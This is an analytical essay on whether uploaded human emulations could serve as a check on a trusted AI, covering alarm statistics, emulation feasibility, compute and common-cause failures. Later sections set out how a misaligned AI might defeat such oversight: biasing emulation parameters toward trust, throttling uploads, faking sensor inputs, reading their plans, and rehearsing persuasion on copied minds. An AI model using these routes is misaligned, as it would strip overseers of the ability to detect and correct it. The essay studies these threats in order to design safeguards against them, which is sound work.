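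These figures come from AI systems playing simplified games, and nobody knows how many points would separate an uploaded human from the trusted AI. The differences between the games are more informative than any single figure, and suggest that uploaded humans might do tolerably well at weighing arguments both sides present, but badly at finding something an opponent has hidden. AI assistants may or may not help them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites one study in which people working with an AI answered questions better than either did alone, and says others found that the benefit depended heavily on the task.

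Even without following the AI's reasoning, the auditors can check whether its predictions come true. If the AI says that the virus will reach three named cities within a week, they can ask doctors in those cities to test for it. A long record of such checks would be better evidence than any explanation. But the record would build up slowly, and a failure unlike anything in it could still surprise the auditors.

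### False alarms

Suppose the trusted AI has a 1% chance of failing in any year. The uploaded observers catch 90% of failures, and in 2% of good years they wrongly raise an alarm. All three figures are illustrative. In 10,000 such years there would be 100 failures, of which the observers would catch 90. There would also be 9,900 good years, with a false alarm in 198 of them. Only 90 of the 288 alarms would be real:

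0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198) ≈ 31%

The observers are quite accurate, but failures are so much rarer than good years that most of their alarms are false. This result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Chance of failure in a year | Who has to raise the alarm | Alarms that are real | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One observer | 31% | 10% |
| 0.1% | One observer | 4% | 10% |
| 5% | One observer | 70% | 10% |
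| 1% | Both of two independent observers | 95% | 19% |
| 1% | Either of two independent observers | 20% | 1% |
| 1% | Both of two observers, the second sharing half of the first's false alarms | 45% | 19% |

The more reliable the AI is, the more likely an alarm is to be false. This is a problem for the hedge, because people would set it up around an AI they had good reason to trust. Requiring a second observer to agree makes an alarm far more believable but nearly doubles the number of missed failures. Most of the gain depends on the two observers making different mistakes. Two copies of the same engineer, reading the same records, would tend to be wrong together, and if they always agreed, the chance that an alarm is real would fall back to 31%.

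The 2% also has to cover a whole year. Observers who made one judgement an hour would make 8,760 a year, so to stay within 2% they could raise only about one false alarm in 430,000 judgements, assuming their mistakes were independent. If uploaded humans used their extra speed to judge more often, they would have to be even more accurate each time.

Nobody has real values for these rates. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly, but those numbers have to be supplied for each application. Drills with planted failures could provide estimates for the hedge, but only for the kinds of failure that somebody had thought to plant. Someone subverting the AI would presumably also try to cause one of the 10% of failures that observers miss.

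An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. If *p* is the chance that it is real, *B* is the harm that a response would prevent in a real failure, and *C* is the harm the response would do if nothing was wrong, then responding is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

Asking the AI to pause one project might do 1 unit of harm and prevent 100, so it would be worth doing if the alarm had more than about a 1% chance of being real. Attacking the AI's data centres might do 50 units of harm and prevent 100, so the chance would have to be above 33%, and an alarm from the single observer falls just short of that. If the attack would succeed only half the time, *B* drops to 50 and the observers need to be more than 50% sure. A sensible hedge would therefore let the auditor and the veto holder act on much weaker evidence than the opposing force would need.

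People who think that a failed AI would kill everyone will put *B* so high that almost any alarm justifies force. If the yearly chance of failure were really 0.1%, they would attack a healthy AI about 22 times for every failing one. Even at the original 1%, observers would raise about one false alarm in fifty years. Responding to it with force might cause blackouts across several countries, or a war, when the AI was doing something harmless such as making a vaccine.

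False alarms would also make people lose patience with the observers. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes sensible people who disable the off switch because it keeps triggering. They think the switch is probably faulty, and they fear that a rival will launch something worse while they wait. If only 31% of alarms were real, people who dismissed one would be right roughly two times in three, so they would learn to ignore the next.

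## Whether uploaded humans could work at machine speed and scale

Most of the jobs in the hedge require enough uploaded humans to be useful, all thinking much faster than anyone alive. As of late 2026, the closest thing to an uploaded animal is a simulated fruit fly that can't form long-term memories. Emulating a human would require major advances in biology, and running the emulation at machine speed would also require far more computing power.

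### From a brain to a running model

With present methods, copying a brain destroys it. A laboratory preserves the brain with chemicals, cuts it into very thin slices and images them finely enough to show synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice to build a connectome, a complete wiring diagram. Researchers must then work out how each cell responds to signals and how experience changes it before they can run the model and connect it to a real or simulated body.

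*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it only matches what a brain does, and an emulation if it does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A language model trained on someone's diary could write convincingly in their style, but if you asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make up a memory. An emulation would remember the event or tell you that it didn't. The hedge needs emulations in this strict sense because nobody's diary covers an event like the failure of a trusted AI.

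Preservation may be the step closest to ready. According to *Upload the Human*, Eon Systems' page on its plans, company co-founder Aurelia Song invented a method that won both of the Brain Preservation Foundation's prizes.

Scanning and tracing have improved quickly in small animals. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Google, the Janelia Research Campus and others published the diagram in September 2026 after a decade of work. It contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The largest comparable scan of human tissue covers about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons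 in that scan.

Checking is slow because the tracing software makes mistakes. For an earlier map of a female fly's brain, people spent about 19 minutes correcting each neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 14 million person-years. Human neurons are also larger and more tangled than a fly's, so nobody will map a human brain until software does nearly all of this work.

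Better software has already lowered the estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain. In 2023, a report for the Wellcome Trust put the cost of correcting a whole mouse connectome at $7 billion to $21 billion. *Building Brains on a Computer*, from Asimov Press, now estimates that the entire map would take about $100 million and five years, or $1.40 a neuron. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion. Eon's page lists a price about 17,000 times lower, $7 million, for its first human uploads, two years into its plan. Costs in this field have fallen a long way before, but Eon's price is a sales projection, and nobody has yet uploaded even a mouse.

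Working out how the cells behave is probably harder than mapping them. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't fully determine how strongly each one affects the next. Recording the living brain first would help, but nobody has simultaneously recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at single-neuron resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. A team emulating a human would therefore have to predict each neuron's behaviour from its shape, its connections and the molecules in it. Eon claims that its AI already predicts neural firing from anatomy with 70% accuracy and needs only more data, but Zanichelli and colleagues list the problem as unsolved.

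Januszewski and Jain describe a new data set that combines the activity and wiring of the same larval zebrafish, so researchers can test whether one predicts the other. Researchers could also train a brain model until it behaved sensibly and let the training fill in whatever they couldn't measure. But this might make the model more capable without making it more human. It could behave exactly like the original person for thirty seconds and then slowly become someone else, because it learned from experience in a way no human brain does.

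A privately funded team at Stanford University is trying an approach that doesn't require slicing a brain. It plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). A "digital twin" of this kind isn't necessarily an upload, since the scanners show activity at a scale of millimetres, where each point covers thousands of neurons. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) presents the result as a predictive model for research and medicine. The team hopes that a model matching its recordings and people's behaviour closely enough will reveal finer detail than the scanners can record, but this is still a hypothesis.

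The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether models of this kind will help explain how brains work. Advocates of the hedge would care less about explanation than about whether the model had a particular person's memories and judgement, which 140 hours of imaging per volunteer seems very unlikely to supply. A team led by Ruohan Zhang at the University of Warwick expects human digital twins to combine detailed maps of a few regions with statistics about the rest and scans of the individual, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. If an engineer were chosen for her character, a mind built largely from averages might not have it.

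The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of a fly and a larval zebrafish in three to eight years, and of a human in a few decades. The Asimov Press essay also gives an estimate of a few decades. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, thought that detailed biophysical simulation was probably many years away. These forecasts come from an overlapping group of people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, for example, co-wrote both the 2025 report and the 2024 paper. None of the forecasters can say how much a very capable AI would speed up the work.

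### Eon's fly

Eon's simulated fly, announced in March 2026, runs on a brain model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Shiu now leads emulation at Eon. The model takes the wiring of a female fly's brain and treats every neuron as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. In its simplest form, such a unit follows the equation

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I(t)

where V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting value, I(t) is the input from other neurons in units of voltage, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. In Shiu's model, the number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the chemical a neuron releases determines whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours.

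The researchers had to fit only one number, which scaled the strength of every synapse. They chose it so that activating the fly's sugar sensors made a neuron that extends the mouthpart fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. Such a simple model gets a surprising amount right, which suggests that a wiring diagram contains a lot of useful information.

Eon has described its 91% accuracy figure for the model in two ways. Andregg calls it "behavior accuracy" in the announcement, while Eon elsewhere presents it as a match with the real fly's neural responses. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, trace the figure to 164 experimental predictions in the 2024 work, about 149 of which must have been correct. In some tests, researchers compared predicted neural activity with recordings. In others, they silenced or activated particular neurons in real flies to see whether the flies behaved as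 the model predicted. The work concentrated on feeding and antennal grooming, two behaviours biologists already understood well.

Each of Eon's descriptions covers part of the evidence, and neither means that the simulated fly behaves like a real one 91% of the time. The 2024 model didn't have a body. Eon added one later, using an existing physics simulation, so the score can't measure how well the combination behaves.

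The link between brain and body is a weak point. Andregg acknowledges that his team couldn't trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body, so the team used what biologists know about the brain's signals for particular movements and connected those signals to the simulated body. People evidently chose part of the link that produced the fly's behaviors, although Eon's other page says there were "no hand-coded behaviors". The September 2026 map, which includes the nerve cord, could supply some of the missing wiring. At the time of the announcement, Eon had released code for the brain model but not for the new link, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out, so outsiders couldn't check the link.

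The brain model also leaves out a lot of biology. Its neurons stay silent unless stimulated, it has no direct electrical connections between cells, and it mostly omits the chemicals that alter how whole circuits respond. The neuroscientist Eve Marder has shown that different combinations of cell and synapse properties can produce similar activity, so a brain model can match an experiment for the wrong reasons and give wrong results in situations nobody has tested.

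The most important omission for the hedge is plasticity, the process by which experience changes connections. Andregg says that the fly can't form long-term memories. An uploaded engineer built the same way would know the power grid as it was when she died and could never learn how it had changed. She might answer a question well, then forget both the question and her answer, which would make her a poor auditor however fast she read.

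### The computing power for one person

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with about 14,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Asimov Press reports that the simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed and covered about five minutes of brain time, which would have taken ten hours to run. The researchers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has. They were testing whether a computer could handle that many neurons, and their model was far too crude to be a copy of the researcher's mind.

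If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, a similar model would need

14,000 × 120 = 1.68 million GPUs

to keep up with a living person. A speed-up of 1,000 would take 1.68 billion. If each chip used one kilowatt (an illustrative figure), that single person would consume about half of the electricity the world now generates. Adding realistic numbers of synapses could multiply the total by another five to ten.

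A different calculation suggests that far fewer chips might be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory and up to 4 million arithmetic operations a second. At those rates, 86 billion neurons would fit in the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the newest GPUs they consider, and those chips could do the arithmetic in real time. But this calculation treats human neurons as mouse neurons and assumes that exchanging signals doesn't slow the chips down. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the connections between chips as the main bottlenecks in large simulations, and these probably account for much of the gap between 9,000 chips and 1.68 million.

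The required level of biological detail matters even more. In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at several levels of detail. The last two columns below convert their estimates into numbers of chips, assuming for illustration that each chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| What the model includes | Operations per second in real time | Chips in real time | Chips at a speed-up of 1,000 |
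|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 10,000 |
| Individual neurons that fire | 10¹⁸ | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10²² | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Chemical concentrations within each neuron | 10²⁵ | 100 billion | 100 trillion |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 10²⁹ | 10³² |

Most experts at the workshop behind the roadmap thought an uploaded human would need the level of detail in one of the three middle rows. Karnofsky's guess that today's hardware could run an uploaded human is reasonable for the first of those rows but far too optimistic for the other two. Eon's fly and the Fudan model belong in the row for neurons that fire, but neither shows that this is enough detail for a person.

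Buying more chips also stops helping at some point, because signals take time to travel between them. Suppose a model updates once for every millisecond of brain time. At a speed-up of 1,000, each update has to finish in a microsecond, during which light travels 300 metres. Signals between distant parts of a real brain take several milliseconds, so distant chips would have a little longer to communicate. Even so, the machine could be at most a few kilometres across, which is too small for a billion ordinary GPUs with their cooling and power supplies. Reaching that speed would probably take much denser hardware, perhaps with chips designed for emulation.

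Ordinary progress in chips could take a long time to reach such speeds. If chip performance doubled every two years (again an illustration), going from 1/120 of normal speed to 1,000 times normal speed on the same number of chips would take 17 doublings, or 34 years. A very capable AI might shorten that by designing better chips or by finding simpler formulas that reproduce what a neuron does without calculating all of its chemistry. Each such shortcut would give people another reason to question whether the result was still the same person, and proving that it was could be difficult.

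### Life at a thousand times normal speed

At a speed-up of 1,000, an upload experiences about 2.7 years in one day. The human engineer took forty minutes to notice that the AI was diverting electricity. Uploaded engineers watching the grid from the start would have had 28 days to study the problem in that time. Waking the people in charge and convincing them would then have taken three hours, or another 125 days for the uploads, who could spend that time waiting for permission to use a plan they had already made, even an excellent one. To benefit from their speed, they would need authority to take some actions without asking.

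The physical world wouldn't speed up either. To the uploads, a generator that takes ten minutes to start would seem to take a week, and a laboratory culture that needs a day to grow would seem to take 2.7 years. A network delay of 100 milliseconds would feel like 100 seconds, so a conversation between uploads on different continents would be more like an exchange of letters. A team spread across the world for safety would lose much of its ability to think together. The AI would face the same delays. Speed would help the uploads most with reading records, comparing explanations and planning, and much less with testing a virus or repairing a power line.

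Running them at this speed all the time would be wasteful, and probably unbearable for the people involved. A forty-year career would pass in about 15 days, and someone who ran without pause through a ten-year hedge would live through ten thousand years. It would be more sensible to store most of them as checkpoints and wake them when something looked wrong. But then a slower person or an automatic system would have to notice the problem, and waking them would take about half a minute if each chip had to load 288 gigabytes at 10 gigabytes a second. An AI running a thousand times faster than a person would have the equivalent of a full working day before any of them could respond.

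The operators could also run more people at a lower speed. If the computing power needed rises in proportion to speed, the computers that run one person at 1,000 times normal speed could run a thousand people at normal speed. The thousand would be better at checking ten thousand separate instructions, because they could divide the work. One fast person would be better at a long argument in which each step depends on the last, and far better at reacting before a power grid collapses.

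### When the AI thinks better as well as faster

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways for minds to outperform today's humans. They could be like ours but faster, work together in large numbers, or think better than ours. He argues that minds with any one of these advantages could eventually create minds with the others, so all three could achieve the same things given enough time. In the short term, however, which is when the hedge has to work, he thinks that better minds might do things that no number of ordinary ones could.

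The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic about human minds. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines an economy of uploaded humans, or "ems", who typically run about a thousand times faster than people do now. He expected them to arrive before anyone could write an AI of human ability from scratch. He also thought that brains would be hard to improve, because people wouldn't understand them well enough to choose useful changes, and random changes would mostly do damage. Critics reply that some people function well after losing half of their brain, so there may be room to experiment. But the fact that brains can tolerate damage doesn't show that random changes would improve them, and Hanson's view seems more likely to be right about the first uploads.

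Hanson's economy works because ems have no better competitor, whereas the hedge starts with a better competitor, the AI, already in charge. If Hanson is right that brains are hard to improve, the uploads are even worse off, because the AI could keep improving while they stayed much the same.

Hardware would add to the AI's advantage. Suppose both sides have ten million chips, and a copy of the AI needs ten of them to do work for which an uploaded human needs ten thousand. These numbers are illustrative, and the second favors the uploads. The AI could run a million copies against a thousand people. Doubling the speed of every chip would leave that ratio unchanged. The uploads would narrow the gap only if emulation became more efficient faster than AI did. Emulation is at a disadvantage here because it has to reproduce the way a brain works, even where another method would get the same answer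 with less computation.

More people do help with a problem that each of them has some chance of solving. If a thousand different experts each have a 0.1% chance of spotting a hidden flaw, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one spots it is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With a thousand identical copies of one expert, the figure could stay close to 0.1%. If the flaw were beyond human understanding, the figure would be zero no matter how many people looked.

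A 1999 chess match gives some idea of what many people can achieve together. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against more than 50,000 people who voted on each of their moves over the internet, with advice from young experts. The crowd gave him an extremely hard game and played far better than most of its members could have alone, but it still lost to a human player.

The uploads wouldn't always have to win a contest of this kind. Running a hospital's power supply takes skill and quick reactions, and people managed it before there was any AI. An audit is harder, because the AI may have hidden what the auditors are looking for. Uploads acting as an opposing force would have the worst prospects, because they would have to fight an opponent that improves faster and could probably anticipate their plans. Any realistic chance they had would come more from preparation, such as controlling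 a switch the AI can't reach, than from thinking faster during the fight.

### Would the research make AI more dangerous first?

Some people who worry about AI think a finished human emulation would help greatly but that trying to build one would be a mistake. They argue that emulation research will produce partial results for many years before it produces a person. These might include an accurate model of one type of neuron or of the rules by which part of the brain learns. AI developers could use such results right away, and are better equipped to exploit them than neuroscientists are. On this view, the research increases the danger from AI until it succeeds completely, which most projects won't do.

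Some of what emulation researchers say about their own work supports this. Andregg lists the discovery of "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented" among the three uses of emulation, and Eon's business plan includes licensing to AI companies. The Allen Institute suggests that emulation could lead to AI that learns more efficiently. Anyone who fears faster AI progress would see these as drawbacks.

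One reply is that neuroscience hasn't given AI developers much so far. The critics answer that brain emulation hasn't got very far either, so its past harmlessness is little evidence of what will happen when it starts to work. A better reply is that a wiring diagram may be of limited use to someone building an AI with quite different artificial neurons, while an accurate account of how brains learn could be very useful. Funders could therefore support scanning first and leave the learning rules until later. But an upload without those rules would have the same trouble with memory as Eon's fly, so this only postpones the dangerous research.

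Another suggestion is to do all the work inside one secret project and publish nothing until it succeeds. That would take a very large organisation many years, and people would leave, talk or let competitors see that the work could be done.

The argument is much weaker once a trusted AI exists. If that AI is running much of the world, its developers probably don't need clues from brain research to make it powerful. Partial results might help a rival catch up, or help the trusted AI improve faster than its guards, but they could no longer cause the original leap to powerful AI. Supporters of the hedge therefore have a reason to postpone the riskiest research until the AI is in place. But that would leave no uploaded humans to call on if the AI failed in its first years, which are perhaps the most uncertain.

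### Who would build the first uploads

Eon presents itself as the only team able and willing to do this, and plans to start with terminal patients and early adopters who can pay $7 million. These people would have strong personal reasons to volunteer, but they might not know how to run a power grid, and nobody would have selected them for their judgement or restraint.

A small company or a university could still make a decisive discovery. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so a few good researchers can make a large difference. But emulating a human would also require a brain map that might cost billions and, by the Allen Institute's estimate, something like an entire data centre to run the emulation. Few organisations have that much money and computing power to spare. The most likely candidates are large AI developers,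 the governments of rich countries, or partnerships between them.

If capable AI arrives before uploading, its owners could also put thousands of copies to work on tracing neurons, predicting how cells behave and designing faster chips. An independent laboratory might spend decades on the same problems, or rent the AI from its owners. So the first uploaded humans would probably run on an AI developer's hardware, using models of the brain that the trusted AI had helped to write.

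## Whether one cause could disable both the AI and its human check

Suppose the trusted AI has spent five years helping to create uploaded humans by correcting the wiring diagrams, writing the software that sets the strength of each synapse, and designing the chips. Then it starts diverting electricity to the unexplained laboratories, and the uploaded engineers look at the readings and report nothing wrong. They may be right, but if the AI was already misaligned while it was helping to build them, their report is very weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

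Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure: one cause disables both a system and its backup. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. Typical causes in ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* include vibration, temperature and poor maintenance. That method divides a component's failures into a share that comes from a common cause and a remainder that is the component's own. Applied to the hedge, it gives

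chance of unprotected failure = p × [b + (1 − b) × q]

where p is the chance that the AI fails, b is the share of those failures that also disable the hedge, and q is the chance that the hedge fails for reasons of its own. The table shows the result for p = 5%. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Share of AI failures that also disable the hedge (b) | q = 30% | q = 10% | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
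| 0 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

If b is 60%, even uploads who never failed for reasons of their own would leave a 3% chance of disaster. Much less reliable uploads, with q at 30%, would leave a lower chance if b were only 20%. On these numbers, money is better spent on separating the uploads from the AI than on making the uploads more reliable.

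The engineering model fits the hedge imperfectly, because b depends on the kind of failure. Somebody trying to subvert the AI would look for weaknesses it shares with its human check, whereas vibration doesn't target the part that two pumps share. If half of all failures were subversion with a b of 90%, and half were unintentional errors with a b of 10%, the overall figure would be 50%, and it would rise as attackers learned what the two systems had in common.

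### How the AI's failure could reach the uploads

The most direct way one cause could disable both the AI and its human check is through the emulation itself. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) propose software that would learn to convert detailed images of brain tissue and its molecules into the numbers a simulation needs. They call it a compiler, after the programs that turn human-readable code into machine instructions. A very capable AI would be an obvious choice to write it.

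The compiler would produce a range of plausible values for each synapse because, as Zanichelli and colleagues warn, structure alone leaves many of them unconstrained. A person or an AI would then have to choose a value from each range. An AI that wanted trusting overseers might choose values that made them slightly more trusting, and those values would still fit the scan. Nobody knows enough neuroscience to do this today, but an AI that could build a working copy of a person might know enough.

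A shared flaw could also arise by accident. If the compiler got one type of synapse wrong, it would repeat the error in every brain it processed. A thousand experts chosen for their different training would then share a flaw that none of them had before they were uploaded.

Even a faithful emulation could run on the AI's computers and electricity. The AI could cut the power, but slowing the uploads down would be harder to notice, because an upload feels the same at ten times normal speed as at a thousand. An upload could detect the change only by checking an outside clock, which the host computer would supply. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that a host would also have access to the activity of the whole emulated brain, making it comparatively easy to read memories and mental states. An AI running the host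 might therefore learn of a plan to shut it down while the uploads were still making the plan.

Moving the uploads to a different building from the AI wouldn't help much if the computers in both places ran the same operating system and got updates from the same source. An ordinary compiler can also insert a flaw into every program it translates, and engineers wouldn't find it by reading the original code. Emulation software may also contain neural networks that predict how cells behave. If the builders adapted a copy of the trusted AI for this, that copy could pick up the AI's misalignment from harmless-looking training data, as related models did in experiments by Cloud and colleagues.

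Uploads also perceive the world only through the inputs their computer gives them. If the AI manages the power grid's sensors, it can show uploaded engineers a false picture of the grid, even if they were copied perfectly and run on a completely separate machine. An unintentional error could also mislead both the AI and the uploads. If a faulty laboratory test convinced the AI that a new virus was spreading, the same test would probably convince the uploads. Asking doctors in other cities to check would help only if they used a different test.

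Finally, the AI could leave the uploads' minds and computers alone and talk them round. Uploads have an unusual weakness here, because anyone with a copy of them can rehearse. The AI could try an argument on the copy, restore the copy to its earlier state and try another. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of working (an illustrative figure), the chance of finding at least one that worked in 300 attempts would be

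1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

An AI that obtained a copy of an upload could rehearse arguments on it, then use a successful one against the uploads on duty. Some people might resist every argument. The AI also can't rehearse without a copy, so securing stored checkpoints is as important as protecting the running uploads.

### Separate makers, similar mistakes

An obvious way to guard against a shared failure is to have people with no connection to the AI's developer build the uploads. Software engineers once had high hopes for a similar idea, called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the chance that most of them are wrong at once is tiny.

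In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Programs that passed 200 random tests were given a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had already survived several million tests.

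Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed, and on two of those tests eight failed. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that reanalyzes the data, gives the expected number of joint failures as 127 if the programs had failed independently.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is zero but forgot that they also do at 180 degrees. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up at both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer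 in the group wrote a program with several of these shared faults.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents, using models from several companies, produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, against 115 expected. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same tests.

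Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Voting mostly removed mistakes peculiar to individual programs and left the ones that many programs shared.

Parts of a problem can be hard for everyone who attempts it. Two laboratories that had never spoken could therefore misunderstand the same feature of a neuron, especially if their researchers had learned from the same textbooks. An AI trained on human writing could also share blind spots with human judges. If no person had thought of a certain danger, the AI and the uploads might both fail to look for it.

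An uploaded engineer and an AI are probably less alike than two student programs of a few hundred lines, which should lower b. People can also ask questions, doubt what they see and correct one another, which none of the programs could do. But people can talk one another into a mistake, and someone might deliberately try to fool both the engineer and the AI, whereas nobody chose the radar data to fool the programs. So the experiments are good evidence that having separate makers doesn't bring b to zero, but they give almost no help in estimating b. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and they didn't conclude that multiple versions were useless.

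Measuring b directly would be very hard. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independent failure when software has to be extremely reliable. The difficulty is worse for the hedge, since a good estimate of b would require the trusted AI to fail many times.

### Testing whether a copy is faithful

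Builders who can't rule out a flaw in an upload can still look for one. Linssen and Koene assume that brain emulation will work and ask how anyone would know that a particular emulation had worked. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match those of the real person, and recommend a large battery of tests.

Some of the tests would measure how often and when the emulated brain's neurons fire, whether groups of them fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. Others would test the person, who might have to remember which letter appeared three places back in a sequence, sort cards by a rule that changes without warning, name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, or recall something from her own childhood. Professional tests could cover her skill at running a grid. The aim is for the upload's results to match the original engineer's,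 not to be high, so the upload of a dyslexic engineer should also be dyslexic.

Engineers can also vary the simulation and see whether the results change. A simulation advances in small steps of time, and if the steps are too long, the neurons start to fire artificially in unison. If halving the step changes the upload's scores, the original step was probably too long. This test can catch a bad software setting, but not a wrong assumption that both versions share.

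Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient". They also expect uploading itself to change someone's personality, needs and goals, so a poor match might mean that the copy is bad, or that it is accurate but the person has changed in response to losing her body. They suggest running the first tests immediately after uploading, before she has had much time to react.

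Most of these tests were designed for patients and students. They don't measure whether this person would contradict an AI that everybody else trusts, and the hedge depends on that. Testers could put the engineer through staged emergencies before the scan, give her AI advice that was sometimes wrong, and record when she overruled it. They would then put her upload through new emergencies of the same kind. But if she rejected 80 out of 100 pieces of bad advice and the upload rejected 70, the difference could plausibly be chance, so even a hundred emergencies with bad advice might not reveal a meaningful loss of independence.

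The tests would also have to stay secret from whoever built the upload, because an AI that knew them could adjust the emulation until it passed. Kording and colleagues want researchers to fix their benchmarks in advance and to test each model on interventions that weren't used to tune it, such as an unfamiliar drug, because a flexible model can fit its tuning data and fail on anything else. They were worried about ordinary inaccuracy, but the same precaution would help against deliberate deception, provided that the AI didn't run the laboratory that set the tests.

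### A mind that seems human at first

Critics of brain emulation object that if the builders use training to fill gaps in their measurements, the upload may at first seem like the original person and later diverge. No short test could rule this out.

Researchers already fill gaps this way in flies. Kording and colleagues describe a model of the fly's visual system. Its makers measured the wiring, chose a visual task and adjusted the missing values until the model could perform the task. This method can recover useful values, but they may need refitting if the task changes. For an uploaded engineer, the task might be to talk and reason as she did in a set of recordings, but those recordings wouldn't show how she would respond when the trusted AI failed.

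Two systems can behave the same way but work differently inside. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time* (2026) describes small artificial networks that learned the same task by different internal mechanisms, depending on how their training began. Far more mechanisms could produce a human brain's behaviour, though measurements of the brain's wiring and molecules would rule many of them out.

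An upload is most likely to go wrong in how it learns. Electrical signals in the brain take milliseconds, but the chemical and genetic changes that turn experience into lasting memory can take hours or days and are harder to observe. If the upload used a substitute for the brain's own learning rule, it might keep the engineer's memories but form opinions differently.

High speed leaves little time to catch this. Suppose an upload starts out accepting 10% of the AI's bad advice, and that the figure rises by half a percentage point each week she experiences. A test lasting one subjective week would almost certainly miss the change. At 1,000 times human speed, she would live through about 143 weeks in one calendar day and end it accepting roughly 81%. These numbers are invented, and people change with experience anyway, but slow divergence could become urgent in a similar way.

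Testers could use the speed to put an upload through a subjective year in about nine hours and see whether she had become erratic or unusually obedient. They couldn't see in that time whether the original engineer would have changed in the same way, because she would need a full year to have a year's experience.

The best reply to the critics is to leave fewer gaps. The compiler that Kording and colleagues propose would infer each synapse's properties from the molecules around it, which should reduce the need to tune a model to a task. Training it would require detailed molecular images of tissue paired with recordings of the same tissue's activity, and large enough sets of such data don't exist yet. Even with enough data, an image of preserved tissue may not show all of the chemical history that affects how a brain learns.

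Operators could also limit how far an upload diverged by restarting her from a checkpoint after a short shift. An hour of experience might be enough to keep a hospital supplied through a sudden emergency, although at a speed-up of 1,000 it would last only 3.6 seconds of real time. An hour would be far too short to audit ten years of records.

### What it would cost to separate them

Making the emulations before trusting the AI with the work would keep the AI out of the most sensitive step. This might be impossible, since human emulation may not be feasible without advanced AI. Any early uploads would probably be slower and less accurate than later ones, and their knowledge would go out of date in storage.

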